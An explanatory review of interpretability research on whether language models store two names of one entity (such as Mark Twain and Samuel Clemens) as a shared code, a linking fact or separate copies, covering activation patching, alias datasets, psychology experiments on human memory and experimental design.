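# Activation patching and representational similarity between two names of one entity in language models

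## Three ways a model can know two names belong to one person

Mark Twain was the pen name of Samuel Clemens, the American novelist who grew up in Hannibal, Missouri. Two names for the same person, place or thing are called co-referring names. A language model's training text includes both of Twain's names, though the pen name presumably appears far more often. A model may complete both "Mark Twain grew up in the town of" and "Samuel Clemens grew up in the town of" with "Hannibal". At least three different arrangements inside the model could produce these matching answers.

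A model may map "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" to one internal representation, from which it retrieves facts about the man. It may instead store those facts only under "Mark Twain", along with the fact that Samuel Clemens is Mark Twain. Or it may have learned the same facts twice, such as that he grew up in Hannibal, once from texts that use the pen name and once from texts that use the birth name. The difference matters to anyone who wants to correct or delete what a model has learned about a person, because if the model stores a fact separately under each name, correcting it under one would leave it unchanged under the other.

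An entity's main name is the one under which a model answers questions about it most reliably, here presumably Mark Twain. Its other names are aliases. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) documents models that answer a question correctly when it uses one name for an entity but fail when it uses another.

### Where a model gathers the facts about a name

A model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, a few dozen of them in the models that researchers usually open up. An activation is the vector at one token and one layer. Paperno (2026), in *Frege in the (Residual) Stream*, puts its typical length at about 4,000 numbers and stresses that no layer overwrites what it receives. Each layer reads the vector and adds something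 to it, so every token carries a running sum up through the network. Researchers call that running vector the residual stream. For token i at layer ℓ, leaving out some normalising steps, the rule is

x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

where x is the activation, a is the contribution of the layer's attention part and m the contribution of its MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and in these models it can only look backwards, at tokens that came earlier. The MLP works on each token alone. Many researchers think of it as a store of associations: a certain pattern comes in, and related information comes out.

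A token can't attend to later tokens, so the last token of a name is the first position where a model has access to the whole name. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of the Space Needle in Seattle. At "Space", a model cannot yet add anything about Seattle, since the next word might be "Station" or "Jam". Similarly, "Mark" could begin many names, and "Clemens" without "Samuel" before it might refer to the baseball pitcher Roger Clemens. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) includes an idealised drawing of how a model processes "Michael Jordan". One of the model's many parallel attention heads copies "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", the MLP layers there combine the two and add "basketball", and another head carries that to the end of the sentence, where the model uses it.

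The measurements behind this picture come from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They tested two older models, GPT-2 with 48 layers and GPT-J with 28, each on about 1,200 factual prompts that the model completed correctly. When they stopped the final token from attending to the subject's name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation ("grew up in"), lowered it by 35 to 45%, with the effect at earlier layers. They then translated the activation at the name's last token into the 50 vocabulary words it most favoured. By the upper layers, nearly half of these words also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", the list included Marvel, Ultron, armor and Stark.

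The model appears to collect many facts about a person at the last token of the name. In "Mark Twain grew up in", the last token of "Twain" cannot receive information from the words after it, so the model cannot yet select the fact the sentence will need. Switching off the early MLP layers at that token removed about 88% of the related words, while switching off attention removed less than 30%. The model then extracts the relevant fact at the final token of the prompt. In 68% of the GPT-2 prompts, the update from at least one attention layer had the eventual answer as its top word. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that translation into vocabulary words is only approximate in early layers, but the blocking experiments do not depend on it. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a single vector can hold many facts by constructing a network in which a vector of length 6R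 log(N) + 1 holds the answers to R different questions about any one of N subjects. The proof covers only that constructed network, so it does not show that trained models store facts this way.

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) later ran similar tests on 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*. They also found that the last token of the subject was the important position, but in the Qwen family the earliest attention layers contributed more to recall than the MLPs did, and one of the Llama models tended toward the same pattern. The components that bring two names together at that token may therefore differ between models.

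*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) tested the timing directly on four models with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, the prompt might ask for the capital of France while the copied activation comes from a prompt about Japan, and the patch succeeds if the answer changes to Tokyo. In early and middle layers, patches succeeded 90 to 100% of the time at the country's token and about 2.4% of the time at the final token. In late layers the pattern reversed, with patches succeeding 2 to 4% of the time at the country's token and 88 to 97% at the final token. The entity's identity stays at the name for more than half of the network's depth before it reaches the final token, where the model produces its answer.

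The words before a name can complicate comparisons between names. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) used prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". When they transplanted the activation at the name's last token into a prompt about a different year, the answer shifted towards the club from the original year. A general "2010" component, which they estimated from other people's names, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. The activation at a name's last token therefore encodes the person as presented in that sentence, so prompts meant to compare two names should match in every word before the name. Niwa and colleagues also found a second route, by which information about the year reaches the final token directly, without going through the name.

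Recall also seems to have several contributors at once. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) summarises recent work as showing mechanisms that add up across the subject, the relation and the last token. A model could then have a shared representation of Twain and also a weak record specific to the name "Clemens", and draw on both for one answer.

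### What each arrangement predicts

A shared entity code is a part of the activation that is the same for both names and that the model uses to recall facts about the entity. If the activations for "Twain" and "Clemens" share only "nineteenth-century American writer", that isn't an entity code, because the description fits many other people. Something unique to Twain doesn't qualify either if the model never uses it to recall facts, such as that he grew up in Hannibal. Under this hypothesis, a question takes one step of recall whether it uses the main name or the alias, because recall starts from the code that both names lead to. The model should also be able to recall either all of its facts about Twain from "Samuel Clemens" or none of them, depending on whether that name leads to the code.

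With a linking fact, the same question takes two steps. The model stores the association that Samuel Clemens is Mark Twain, and it must recall that association before it can use anything stored under "Mark Twain". Similarly, to find "the birthplace of the author of *Emma*", a model must first identify Jane Austen. If the link is removed, the model can no longer use the alias to retrieve facts it could reach only through the main name, but it can still retrieve them from the main name as well as before.

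With separate copies, the model again recalls a fact in one step, but each name has its own stored copy. It learned "Twain, Hannibal" and "Clemens, Hannibal" as two facts and needs no connection between them. Its knowledge under the alias should then have gaps where the training texts rarely use that name. If biographers tend to write "Clemens" when they describe his years as a steamboat pilot, a model might answer questions about those years well under that name and questions about his novels badly. It might even fail to confirm that the two names belong to one man.

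A wrong answer under the alias is weak evidence about which of the three arrangements a model uses, because all three can produce one. The alias may not have led to the shared representation of the person, the link between the two names may be missing, or the model may never have stored a second copy of the facts under the alias. Right answers are no better as evidence, so researchers examine the model's activations.

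A link can turn into a shared code partway through the network. Suppose that, at the last token of "Samuel Clemens", a model's first five layers identify the name. The next five retrieve the link to Mark Twain and add Twain's code to the running vector, and later layers use that code to retrieve facts. A comparison of the two names would be accurate for the layer it used, but it would find a shared code at layer 12 and, at layer 4, two activations with little in common, much as if the model kept separate copies.

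Any finding about the two names should therefore be reported with its layer, and published measurements change a good deal with depth. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) scored how well mentions of one entity cluster together and apart from mentions of others. For entities with varied names, the score in Llama-2 7B rose from 0.3 at the input to 0.81 at layer 8, then dropped again by layers 16 and 32. Clustering was much weaker for names with hardly any letters in common. The group that included the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés, scored about 0.5. Twain and Clemens also have hardly any letters in common. Some of the rise by layer 8 may come from the rest of the sentence, which could help identify the entity because Sakata and colleagues gave the model each sentence twice and measured the second mention.

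Under the linking hypothesis, the alias "Samuel Clemens" first gets a code of its own, which supports some recall by itself, and "Mark Twain" is among the things the model recalls from it. This differs from ordinary recognition, in which the model turns a name's tokens into a code over several layers, as it must also do for "Mark Twain". *Patchscopes* (2024), which has a model generate text from its own intermediate activations, shows this process for longer names. Layer by layer, the generated text comes to reflect more of the name's tokens. If the alias has no separate code at any layer, then the supposed link is just the process of turning tokens into a code, and the shared-code hypothesis covers the case.

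The model might also use the link only at the final token, after processing the whole question. In that case, the activation at "Clemens" would not contain Twain's code at any layer, and a search confined to the name would miss the link.

In 1892 the logician Gottlob Frege pointed out that "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to the planet Venus, yet someone who knows that the morning star is the morning star can still learn something from being told that it is the evening star. Frege concluded that an expression has a sense, the way it presents its object, as well as a reference, the object itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* discusses the case of Lois Lane, who believes that Superman can fly but has no such belief about her colleague Clark Kent. Philosophers disagree about what happens in the mind when someone like Lois learns the truth. Recanati's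 *Linking or merging?* contrasts P. F. Strawson's model, in which two mental files on one object must merge, with later theorists' weaker requirement that the thinker link them. Frege's distinction also explains why a shared entity code need only be part of an activation. "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" differ in sound, in the period they are associated with and in the words that tend to appear near them, and a good model can benefit from representing those differences even if it has one code for the man.

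### One node or two: experiments with people

Psychologists tested the same alternatives on human memory in the 1970s. *Memory for information about individuals* (Anderson, 1977) describes the first experiment, which John Anderson and R. Hastie published in 1974, and reports three more. Participants learned facts about a person under two labels, for example that James Bartlett rescued the kitten and that the lawyer caused the accident. They also learned that James Bartlett is the lawyer. For some pairs of labels they learned this identity before the facts, and for others only afterwards. They then judged sentences as true or false in a timed test. Some sentences were direct, in the words they had studied. Others, such as "James Bartlett caused the accident", were inferences that combined a fact about one label with the identity of the two.

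The clearest set of times appears in a later paper, Anderson's *The Processing of Referring Expressions within a Semantic Network* (1978). Here both labels were descriptions, "the smart Russian" and "the tall lawyer", and the times come from the first of four blocks of test trials.

| | Identity learned before the facts | Identity learned after the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | 2310 ms | 1978 ms |
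| Inference | 2388 ms | 2634 ms |

People needed 78 ms more for an inference than for a direct statement when they knew from the start that the Russian was the lawyer, and 656 ms more when they found out later.

Anderson explained the gap with a network of nodes and links. In the first case, people set up one node for the man and attached both labels and all four facts to it. The node doesn't record which label a fact came with, so an inference is no harder than a direct statement. In the second case, people had already built two nodes, each with its own label and two facts, before they heard that these were one person. They then added a link marking the two nodes as identical, and had to follow that link to make an inference. The network also explains the fastest time in the table, which was for direct statements when the identity came late. A node with two facts has fewer irrelevant connections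 to slow the search than a node with four.

The one-node structure is essentially a shared entity code, and two nodes joined by an identity link are essentially a linking fact. Before participants learned the identity, they had two unconnected records. Unlike the participants, a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, has no reaction time to measure, because it runs each token through the same number of layers however hard the question is. An extra step would have to show up as the answer emerging at a later layer, or as a failure when too few layers remain.

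Over the four blocks, the disadvantage for sentences that required inference shrank, and Anderson took this as a sign that people were copying facts from one node to the other. Each time a test sentence brought a fact to mind, they could attach it to the node they meant to keep, while the links to the other node weakened from disuse. The 1978 paper describes the differences between the conditions as disappearing, but the more careful 1977 analysis notes that the disadvantage seemed to level off somewhat above zero. A language model with fixed weights cannot copy facts during testing, but training might have a comparable effect over a longer period, as texts repeat under one name facts the model first encountered under the other.

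Which node people kept seems to have depended on how much information came with it. In the 1974 experiment, when people learned the identity late, inferences about "the lawyer" took almost twice as long as direct statements, whereas inferences about "James Bartlett" took no extra time. Anderson's explanation was that people had moved the proper name to the lawyer's node, because a bare name carries so little information to help people remember it. In the first of the 1977 experiments, participants were right about 94.9% of the facts they had studied under a late-identified profession and about 78.3% of those studied under a late-identified name. The asymmetry disappeared when the third experiment replaced the names with descriptions as rich as the others. By analogy, the name with more facts behind it might become the hub in a model, though nobody has shown this with Anderson's design.

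Even when people have long known that a name and a description refer to the same person, they usually remember which one they read. In a 1973 study that Anderson cites, participants read sentences such as "The first president of the United States was a bad husband" and later had to pick the exact sentence from four. They chose correctly 65.2% of the time. In another 21.4% of cases they picked the same claim about George Washington, about three times as often as either of the two false versions, so they had evidently connected the claim with him. Anderson explains this as a race between working out who the description refers to and taking in the rest of the sentence. If the reader identifies Washington first, the new fact goes straight to his node. Otherwise it goes first to a temporary node for "the first president" and is then copied to Washington's node.

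The single node was hard to produce. The 1974 experiment had shown participants a sketched portrait of each person while they learned the two labels. In the first experiment of 1977, with 16 participants, Anderson left the portraits out, and inferences took 0.68 seconds longer than direct statements in the first round of testing, even when the identity came first. In the second experiment he restored the portraits, and the delay fell to 0.32 seconds. The third experiment reduced it to an average of 91 ms, against 356 ms when the identity came late, by making the single node useful to the learner. Participants first learned four separate words for each portrait (two adjectives, a nationality and a profession) and could work out which adjective belonged with which noun only by thinking of the one person who fitted them all.

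The participants in the experiment without portraits knew who was who, since they had drilled the pairs until they got every one right five times in a row. Anderson thinks they still created a second node when they read a sentence about "the lawyer", because the world has many lawyers and they didn't have to assume this one was James Bartlett. They could state the identity and still store the facts in two places.

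## Choosing the names and checking what the model knows

Anderson taught his participants every fact himself, so he knew what they had learned about the lawyer and about James Bartlett. Researchers who study language models usually start from a finished model, so they have to find pairs of names that appeared in its training text, then test which facts the model can produce for each name. A badly chosen pair gives the same result under all three arrangements, so the later tests can't distinguish between them.

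### Where the pairs come from

Wikidata, a free database of facts about people, places and things, gives each entity a default label and a list of aliases. Wikipedia's redirects also provide alternative names, such as "NYT", which leads to the article on *The New York Times*. Editors tag many redirects with a category such as "from birth names" or "from misspellings". Nishida and colleagues used these tags to build RedirectQA, the dataset behind *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. The examples and counts below are theirs.

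| Kind of alias | Example | What the names share | Pairs in RedirectQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen name or stage name | Jack Back (David Guetta) | Almost nothing | 374 |
| Birth name | Stevland Hardaway Judkins (Stevie Wonder) | Often little | 1,029 |
| Initials | NYT (The New York Times) | First letters | 800 |
| Spelling variant | J M Coetzee (J. M. Coetzee) | Nearly everything | 4,928 |
| Common error | Stan Covaleski (Stan Coveleski) | Nearly everything | 2,884 |

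Both sources need cleaning. For instance, a book's title may redirect to the article on its author, so Nishida and colleagues hand-picked 33 categories that mark real variation in a name. They also dropped any alias that matched another entity's label. Sakata and colleagues describe names and entities as a many-to-many relation. A researcher who overlooks this may conclude that a model fails to connect "Clemens" with Twain when it has interpreted the name as Roger Clemens.

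The default label may not be the name that works best. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) notes that Wikidata's choice of label depends on language and culture and is sometimes arguable. RedirectQA includes a footballer whose Wikipedia article is titled "José García Castro". Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, answered "baseball" when asked what sport he plays under that name, and "soccer" when the question used his nickname, Pepillo II. The main name therefore has to be chosen based on the model's answers. It is safer to choose it with one set of questions and run the experiment with another, since otherwise a few lucky answers can determine the choice.

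Pairs with similar spelling are plentiful but make poor evidence. "J M Coetzee" and "J. M. Coetzee" consist of nearly the same tokens, so their activations will be similar however the model processes them. Spelling is surprisingly informative even for more varied aliases. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell whether two names belonged to one person, using only five measures of spelling and length. On their corpus of 601 pairs, written in both Devanagari and Latin script, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.933. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on same-person and different-person pairs, so guessing gives 0.5.) A classifier that used the model's activations did no better, scoring 0.925.

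They then rebuilt the different-person pairs so that those names also resembled each other, which was necessary to tell whether the activations held any information beyond spelling. With the rebuilt pairs, the spelling classifier's score fell to 0.796, while the activation classifier scored 0.908.

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports single neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that represent particular entities, with the same neuron responding to an entity's spelling variants, acronyms and names in other languages. The acronyms are stronger evidence that the neuron tracks the entity rather than its spelling, since "NYT" shares little text with the full name. For the question about Twain and Clemens, the best pairs are pen names and birth names that share no words.

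### Matched strangers

The activations for "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" may be alike only because both names suggest a nineteenth-century American writer. Comparing them with the activations for a matched stranger, a different person with a similar occupation, country and level of fame, shows how much similarity comes from these shared traits alone.

Gopal and colleagues matched each stranger to a person by occupation, country and the kind of relation between the names, and 99.8% of the strangers had the same occupation as their match. Matching on spelling as well was much harder, and they could bring a stranger's name to within 0.05 of the true pair's similarity score for only 144 of the 601 pairs. Fame requires a separate measure, and either page views or the number of mentions in a training corpus would work.

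A useful stranger for Twain is the short-story writer O. Henry, who also has two names because he was born William Sidney Porter. A researcher can compare the true pairs, Twain with Clemens and O. Henry with Porter, against the crossed pairs, Twain with Porter and O. Henry with Clemens. Every name appears once on each side of the comparison, so if "O. Henry" has an odd activation because it contains an initial, or "Clemens" because it is rare, this affects the true and crossed pairs alike. The stranger's facts must also differ from Twain's, or a later swap could not change the model's answer. Porter came from Greensboro, North Carolina, so an answer of "Greensboro" instead of "Hannibal" would show which man the model had used.

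### How often a different name breaks recall

RedirectQA contains 14,672 facts from Wikidata, covering 16 relations such as occupation and place of birth. Each fact has a question that names the entity by its Wikipedia article title and at least one that names it by a redirect, giving 15,888 pairs of questions with the same correct answer. Nishida and colleagues tested 13 models on these pairs. Ten had public training data and ranged from 400 million to 32 billion parameters. The other three were Llama 3.1 8B, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini from 2024. Each prompt started with 15 solved examples about other relations to show what kind of answer to give.

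All 13 models sometimes got a fact right under one name and wrong under the other. Spelling variants caused the fewest of these changes, and alternative names and abbreviations caused the most. Common errors were generally in between. Initials were especially hard, while long versions of a name were easier, perhaps because they often contain the familiar version. Larger models tended to be more consistent than smaller ones in the same family. A second wording of the questions produced much the same pattern.

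In a preliminary test, Nishida and colleagues added redirects to PopQA, an older set of questions, and gave 14,489 pairs to Pythia-12B.

| | Right under the article title | Wrong under the article title |
|---|---|---|
| Right under the redirect | 4,285 | 608 |
| Wrong under the redirect | 2,821 | 6,775 |

The model answered correctly under one name but not the other in 23.7% of pairs. This figure understates the problem, because in nearly half of all pairs the model answered incorrectly under both names. When it answered correctly under the article title, it failed under the redirect 40% of the time. When it failed under the title, it answered correctly under the redirect 8% of the time, and some of those correct answers must be lucky guesses.

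These failures could come from any of the three arrangements, so Nishida and colleagues looked in the training data for evidence that would tell the arrangements apart. Two aliases can appear equally often in the text even though one belongs to someone famous and the other to someone obscure. If a model stores facts separately under each name, only the alias's own frequency should matter, and the model should do equally well on both. If the names are connected, the model should do better on the famous person's alias, because it can also use everything it learned under the main name.

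They used software to count how often each entity appeared in the training text (or a tenth of it for the OLMo 2 models), both under any name and under the name in the question. They then computed partial correlations, which measure how accuracy varies with one count after removing what the other count explains. For article titles in Pythia-12B, accuracy had a partial correlation of 0.148 with the entity's total count and −0.009 with the title's own count. For redirects, the figures were 0.146 and 0.064. Mentions under other names therefore seem to help, which suggests that the model does not learn each name in complete isolation. The redirect's own frequency also matters, so the names are not interchangeable.

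The evidence for this partial coupling is weak. A correlation of 0.15 accounts for about 2% of the variation in accuracy. The analysis also covers only 4,284 of the 30,560 fact-name combinations, because the software had to find the name at least once in the text. If the software undercounts rare aliases, some of the effect of an alias's own frequency will be mistaken for an effect of the total.

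The effect of size also differs between model families. Among redirects in Pythia, the partial correlation with the entity's total frequency rose from 0.091 in the smallest model to 0.146 in the largest. In OLMo 2 it fell from 0.125 to 0.065, while the correlation with the alias's own frequency rose from 0.084 to 0.114. Larger OLMo 2 models therefore seem to depend more on the particular name, although they answer more questions correctly overall, and Nishida and colleagues note that the models' training budgets differed.

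*LMEnt* (2025) addresses the same issue with a training corpus that labels every mention of an entity, including pronouns and phrases such as "the 47th president". Among facts that came up often in training, those a model answered correctly had a slightly larger share of passages that explicitly named both the subject and the answer. This suggests that the form of a mention affects what a model learns from it, but the comparison doesn't separate proper aliases like "Samuel Clemens" from pronouns.

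### When facts carry over but the identity does not

Nishida and colleagues also asked Pythia-12B directly whether two names belonged together, with questions such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" Each true pair came with two false ones, one made by changing a letter and the other by substituting a similar entity. The model affirmed 33.4% of the true pairs and 28.9% of the false ones. Its balanced accuracy was 0.522, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

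The model's recall of facts carried over best between spelling variants, yet it affirmed only 30.5% of those pairs, compared with 38.6% for alternative names and abbreviations. The questions may partly explain this mismatch. Changing one letter of a misspelling often produces another misspelling, so "yes" is arguably correct for some of the pairs that counted as false.

Suppose a model answers that both Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens grew up in Hannibal, but answers "no" when asked whether they are the same man. Separate copies of the hometown fact would easily explain this. A shared entity code would too, because both names can lead to the same code even if the model hasn't stored the fact that they co-refer. To answer the identity question, the model must compare two names in one prompt, which recalling a hometown does not require. A linking fact becomes less likely, since the model should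 be able to state a link it uses regularly, but a yes-or-no question may be a poor way to elicit it.

Yes-or-no questions are risky because models lean heavily towards one answer. When Gopal and colleagues asked in English about names in Latin script, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 56.3% of the true pairs and rejected 99.6% of the false ones. Gemma-2-2b recognised 98.1% of the true pairs but rejected only 41.5% of the false ones. Gemma would seem to know almost every alias if it were tested only on true pairs.

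The bias can also hide knowledge. On names in Devanagari with questions in Marathi, Qwen's balanced accuracy was 0.525, about the same as Pythia's in the other study. When Gopal and colleagues added a fixed number to Qwen's margin (its score for "yes" minus its score for "no"), balanced accuracy rose to 0.879. The model already ranked true pairs above false ones, but its threshold for "yes" was far too high. No one has reported the same correction for Pythia-12B, so its 0.522 may reflect a lack of knowledge or a badly placed threshold.

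### The check to run before opening the model

Before any internal test, a researcher should find out which facts the model can recall under each name. Each fact should be asked for under both the main name and the alias, in several wordings, with the words before the name kept identical for the two names. Facts that are easy to guess are no use. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) reports that a model scored above zero even on questions about invented names, because questions about gender or occupation have few likely answers. To filter out such questions, a researcher can ask each one with a made-up name and discard those the model still gets right.

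The identity question should be asked in both orders, as "Is Samuel Clemens Mark Twain?" and "Is Mark Twain Samuel Clemens?", and as a sentence completion starting from each name, because models often learn an identity in only one direction. Each question about a true pair should have a counterpart about a matched stranger. If the model chooses between lettered options, the question should be repeated with the letters swapped. Gopal and colleagues counted an identity as known only if the model answered correctly both when A meant yes and when B did, which prevents a model biased toward one letter from passing.

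Each fact then falls into one of four cells.

| The model recalls the fact under | What the cell is for |
|---|---|
| Both names | Comparing activations, testing a probe across names, swapping with a stranger, removing a suspected link |
| The main name only | Swapping the main name's activation into the alias's prompt, looking for a link that fails |
| The alias only | Showing that the alias has facts of its own, swapping in the opposite direction |
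| Neither name | A baseline for similarity without recall |

Facts the model recalls under both names suit comparisons of activations and tests of probes (simple classifiers trained on activations), but not swaps between the two names. If "Twain" and "Clemens" both lead to "Hannibal", copying one name's activation into the other's prompt leaves the answer at "Hannibal" under every hypothesis. The swap has to use an activation from a different person's name, so that the answer can change, for example to "Greensboro".

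The most valuable facts are those the model recalls under only one name, and they are also the rarest. If the model answers correctly for "Mark Twain" but not for "Samuel Clemens", there is a correct answer that a swap between the names can restore. These facts also provide evidence about the hypotheses before any activations are examined. If the two names share a complete code, the model should recall either all the facts it knows under the main name or none of them when given the alias. Recalling only some of them under the alias counts against that hypothesis, provided the failures persist across wordings.

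Facts that the model recalls only from the alias are even harder to explain by a link between the names. If the model can't recall a fact from "Twain", following a link from "Clemens" to "Twain" can't retrieve it. The model must have stored the fact with the alias or guessed it. For Pythia-12B, 608 of the PopQA pairs were in this category, before any screening for guesses.

Answers about whether the two names refer to the same entity divide each cell further. If a model identifies Clemens as Twain but can't recall Clemens's hometown, it may link the names but fail at the second step. If it also gets the identity wrong, the link may be missing. A test that removes a suspected link needs cases where the model gets both the identity and the fact under the alias right, because removing the link can only disrupt a correct answer if the model gave one before.

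Strict sorting leaves few usable pairs. For their swaps, Gopal and colleagues required the model to fail with both names in Devanagari and succeed with the version that supplied the activation, across all wordings and letter assignments. Of 120 people they held back for testing, 12 qualified in Marathi, 15 in Hindi and 24 in English. At similar rates, a researcher who wants fifty usable pen names would need to start with several hundred. It also helps to sort the facts with some wordings and run the swaps with others, because some answers fall in the "main name only" cell by chance with one phrasing and would be correct with another without any intervention.

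### Questions whose answers depend on the name

Hannibal is the right answer under either name. A good set of questions also includes some whose answers change when the names are swapped, to check that an experiment hasn't simply replaced one word with another.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses W. V. Quine's example of the painter Giorgione, who was so called because of his size (the name means roughly "big George"). He was also called Barbarelli, but it is false that Barbarelli was so called because of his size. "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" differ in the same way, since only "Mark Twain" comes from a call used on Mississippi riverboats. A simpler question is whether a name appears on the cover of *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. The answer is yes for "Mark Twain" and no for "Samuel Clemens", although both names refer to the book's author.

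These questions make a later swap easier to interpret. If copying part of the activation from "Twain" to "Clemens" restores the hometown but the answer about the cover is still "no", that part seems to represent the man but not his pen name. If both answers change, the swap may have overwritten the alias entirely. Questions about the number of letters in a name, another of the encyclopedia's examples, work less well for language models because tokens hide the spelling.

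Belief reports, like those about Lois Lane, are a subtler case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports*, "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is strong" are either both true or both false, but the two names do not seem freely interchangeable after "Lois believes that".

Early models showed no sign of encoding whether one way of referring to something can replace another without changing a sentence's truth. Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, gave GPT-2-XL and BERT-large pairs of sentences that differed only in how they referred to a person or thing. "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" can differ in truth, because she may not know that Gagarin was first. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" are always both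 true or both false. A probe separated the two kinds of pair perfectly, but it could do so by detecting verbs such as "wants". When Wu and colleagues put a verb of each kind into every sentence, so that the correct answer depended on which clause contained the change, the probe's accuracy fell to 50.4% for GPT-2-XL and 51.0% for BERT. They used a name and a description instead of two names, partly because suitable pairs of proper names were hard to collect.

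A belief report can also have two readings. In an example from *Does a neural model understand the de re / de dicto distinction?* (Kamath and Bradford, 2023), Lilo believes an alien is on the loose. On the *de dicto* reading, she thinks of the creature as an alien. On the *de re* reading, her belief is about a particular creature that happens to be an alien, whether or not she knows it. Co-referring names are interchangeable on the *de re* reading. *Reasoning about Ambiguous Definite Descriptions* (2023) found that models of that time were unreliable at telling the readings apart and weakest on *de re* cases. The prompt should therefore rule out the *de re* reading: "Ann knows that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*. She has never heard the name Samuel Clemens. Would she say that Samuel Clemens wrote it?" The right answer is no, but it would be yes if Ann had read his biography.

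Models now handle false beliefs far better, and researchers have begun to work out how. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied stories in which someone moves an object while a character isn't looking. In Qwen2.5-14B, one group of attention heads in layers 29 to 35 detects that the character's belief no longer matches the world, and later heads retrieve either the old location or the new one.

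Much the same group of heads is active in a Python task that closely resembles the two-name question. After b = a, both variables refer to the same list, so a change made through one also affects the other. After b = a.copy(), b is a separate list and keeps its old value when a changes. The pattern of effects across heads in the code task correlated at 0.90 with the pattern for beliefs. Sahin and colleagues also extracted the difference between the two code cases and added it to prompts about beliefs. This shifted the answers by 15.6 logits, compared with 20.9 for a difference extracted from beliefs themselves. Qwen2.5-14B evidently has a mechanism for separating what someone believes from what is true. However, the experiments only cover object locations and variable values, and none involves a person with two names.

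A model can fail a belief question for reasons unrelated to names. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026) recounts the finding of Suzgun and colleagues (2025) that models often fail to acknowledge a user's stated belief when the belief is false, and describes the models as fact-checking the claim instead. A model that does this would say that Ann believes Clemens wrote the book, because he did write it. Including a few false beliefs that involve only one name will show whether the model does this. Success on belief reports shows that the model has kept track of which name the sentence used, but it doesn't refute a shared code, because that code need only be part of the activation.

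### Pairs with a known answer

A similarity measure or a swap should first be tested on a case where the answer is already clear, such as one name in two different sentences. Whatever the model does with "Samuel Clemens", it should reach the same code for "Mark Twain" in a sentence about rivers as in a sentence about newspapers. If the method cannot detect that, a negative result for two different names is not evidence that their codes differ. The same-name score also provides a ceiling for interpreting the score for Twain and Clemens, and the score for the matched strangers provides a floor. The sentences should not place Twain at different times of his life, because Niwa and colleagues found that the activation at the name also contains information about the year in the prompt.

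Researchers can create a link between two names by teaching the model an invented alias. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did this in 2023 by fine-tuning (further training) a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on facts about 4,000 famous people, with each person's name replaced by a random string. Separate documents defined the strings in the form "[tag] xyz Cleopatra", where the tag was one of two meaningless strings. One tag always marked true definitions and the other false ones, because the researchers mainly wanted to test whether the model would learn which source to trust.

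The most useful aliases here come from the second stage of training, where the model saw a definition of each alias but no questions or other facts about it. The model answered questions about the aliased people better when the definition had the trustworthy tag. The tag could make a difference only through the definition, so the model must have combined "xyz is Cleopatra" with what it already knew about Cleopatra. It could also sometimes answer "What is the name of xyz?", but less accurately. Definitions that put the alias after the person's name worked very poorly.

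The same experiment includes a case close to separate copies. For some aliases, the training data contained questions and answers but no definition, so the model learned facts about "abc" without being told who abc was. It may still have inferred who abc was from those facts. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes work by Treutlein and colleagues (2024) in which fine-tuned models identified something from clues scattered over many documents, none of them sufficient alone. A cleaner control would teach facts about invented people, or facts too general to identify anyone.

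Knowing what a model was taught also doesn't tell us how the model stored it. Training on "xyz is Cleopatra" could create a link that the model follows in two steps, or it could adjust the early layers so that "xyz" directly produces Cleopatra's representation. The taught alias is therefore an example of a link only if further tests confirm that the model recalls Cleopatra in two steps. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used a linear probe on the activations from questions about an alias to detect whether the alias's definition had appeared in training. With their standard word order, which put a tag first, the probe did no better than chance even though the definitions had improved the model's answers, so a simple probe can evidently miss an association that the model can use. The probe succeeded when the definitions began with the alias instead.

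Teaching a model new aliases creates a complication, because its activations can encode when it learned each name. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, gave 16,000 people invented names, some of them random strings and others phrases such as "prickly cyan mouse". They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on the names in six successive batches. A probe could then tell names in the first batch from names in the last with about 90% accuracy, including names it was not trained on. After thirty more rounds of training on all the batches mixed together, accuracy for the random strings fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected by chance. The activation direction that separates earlier names from later ones also overlaps with the one that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

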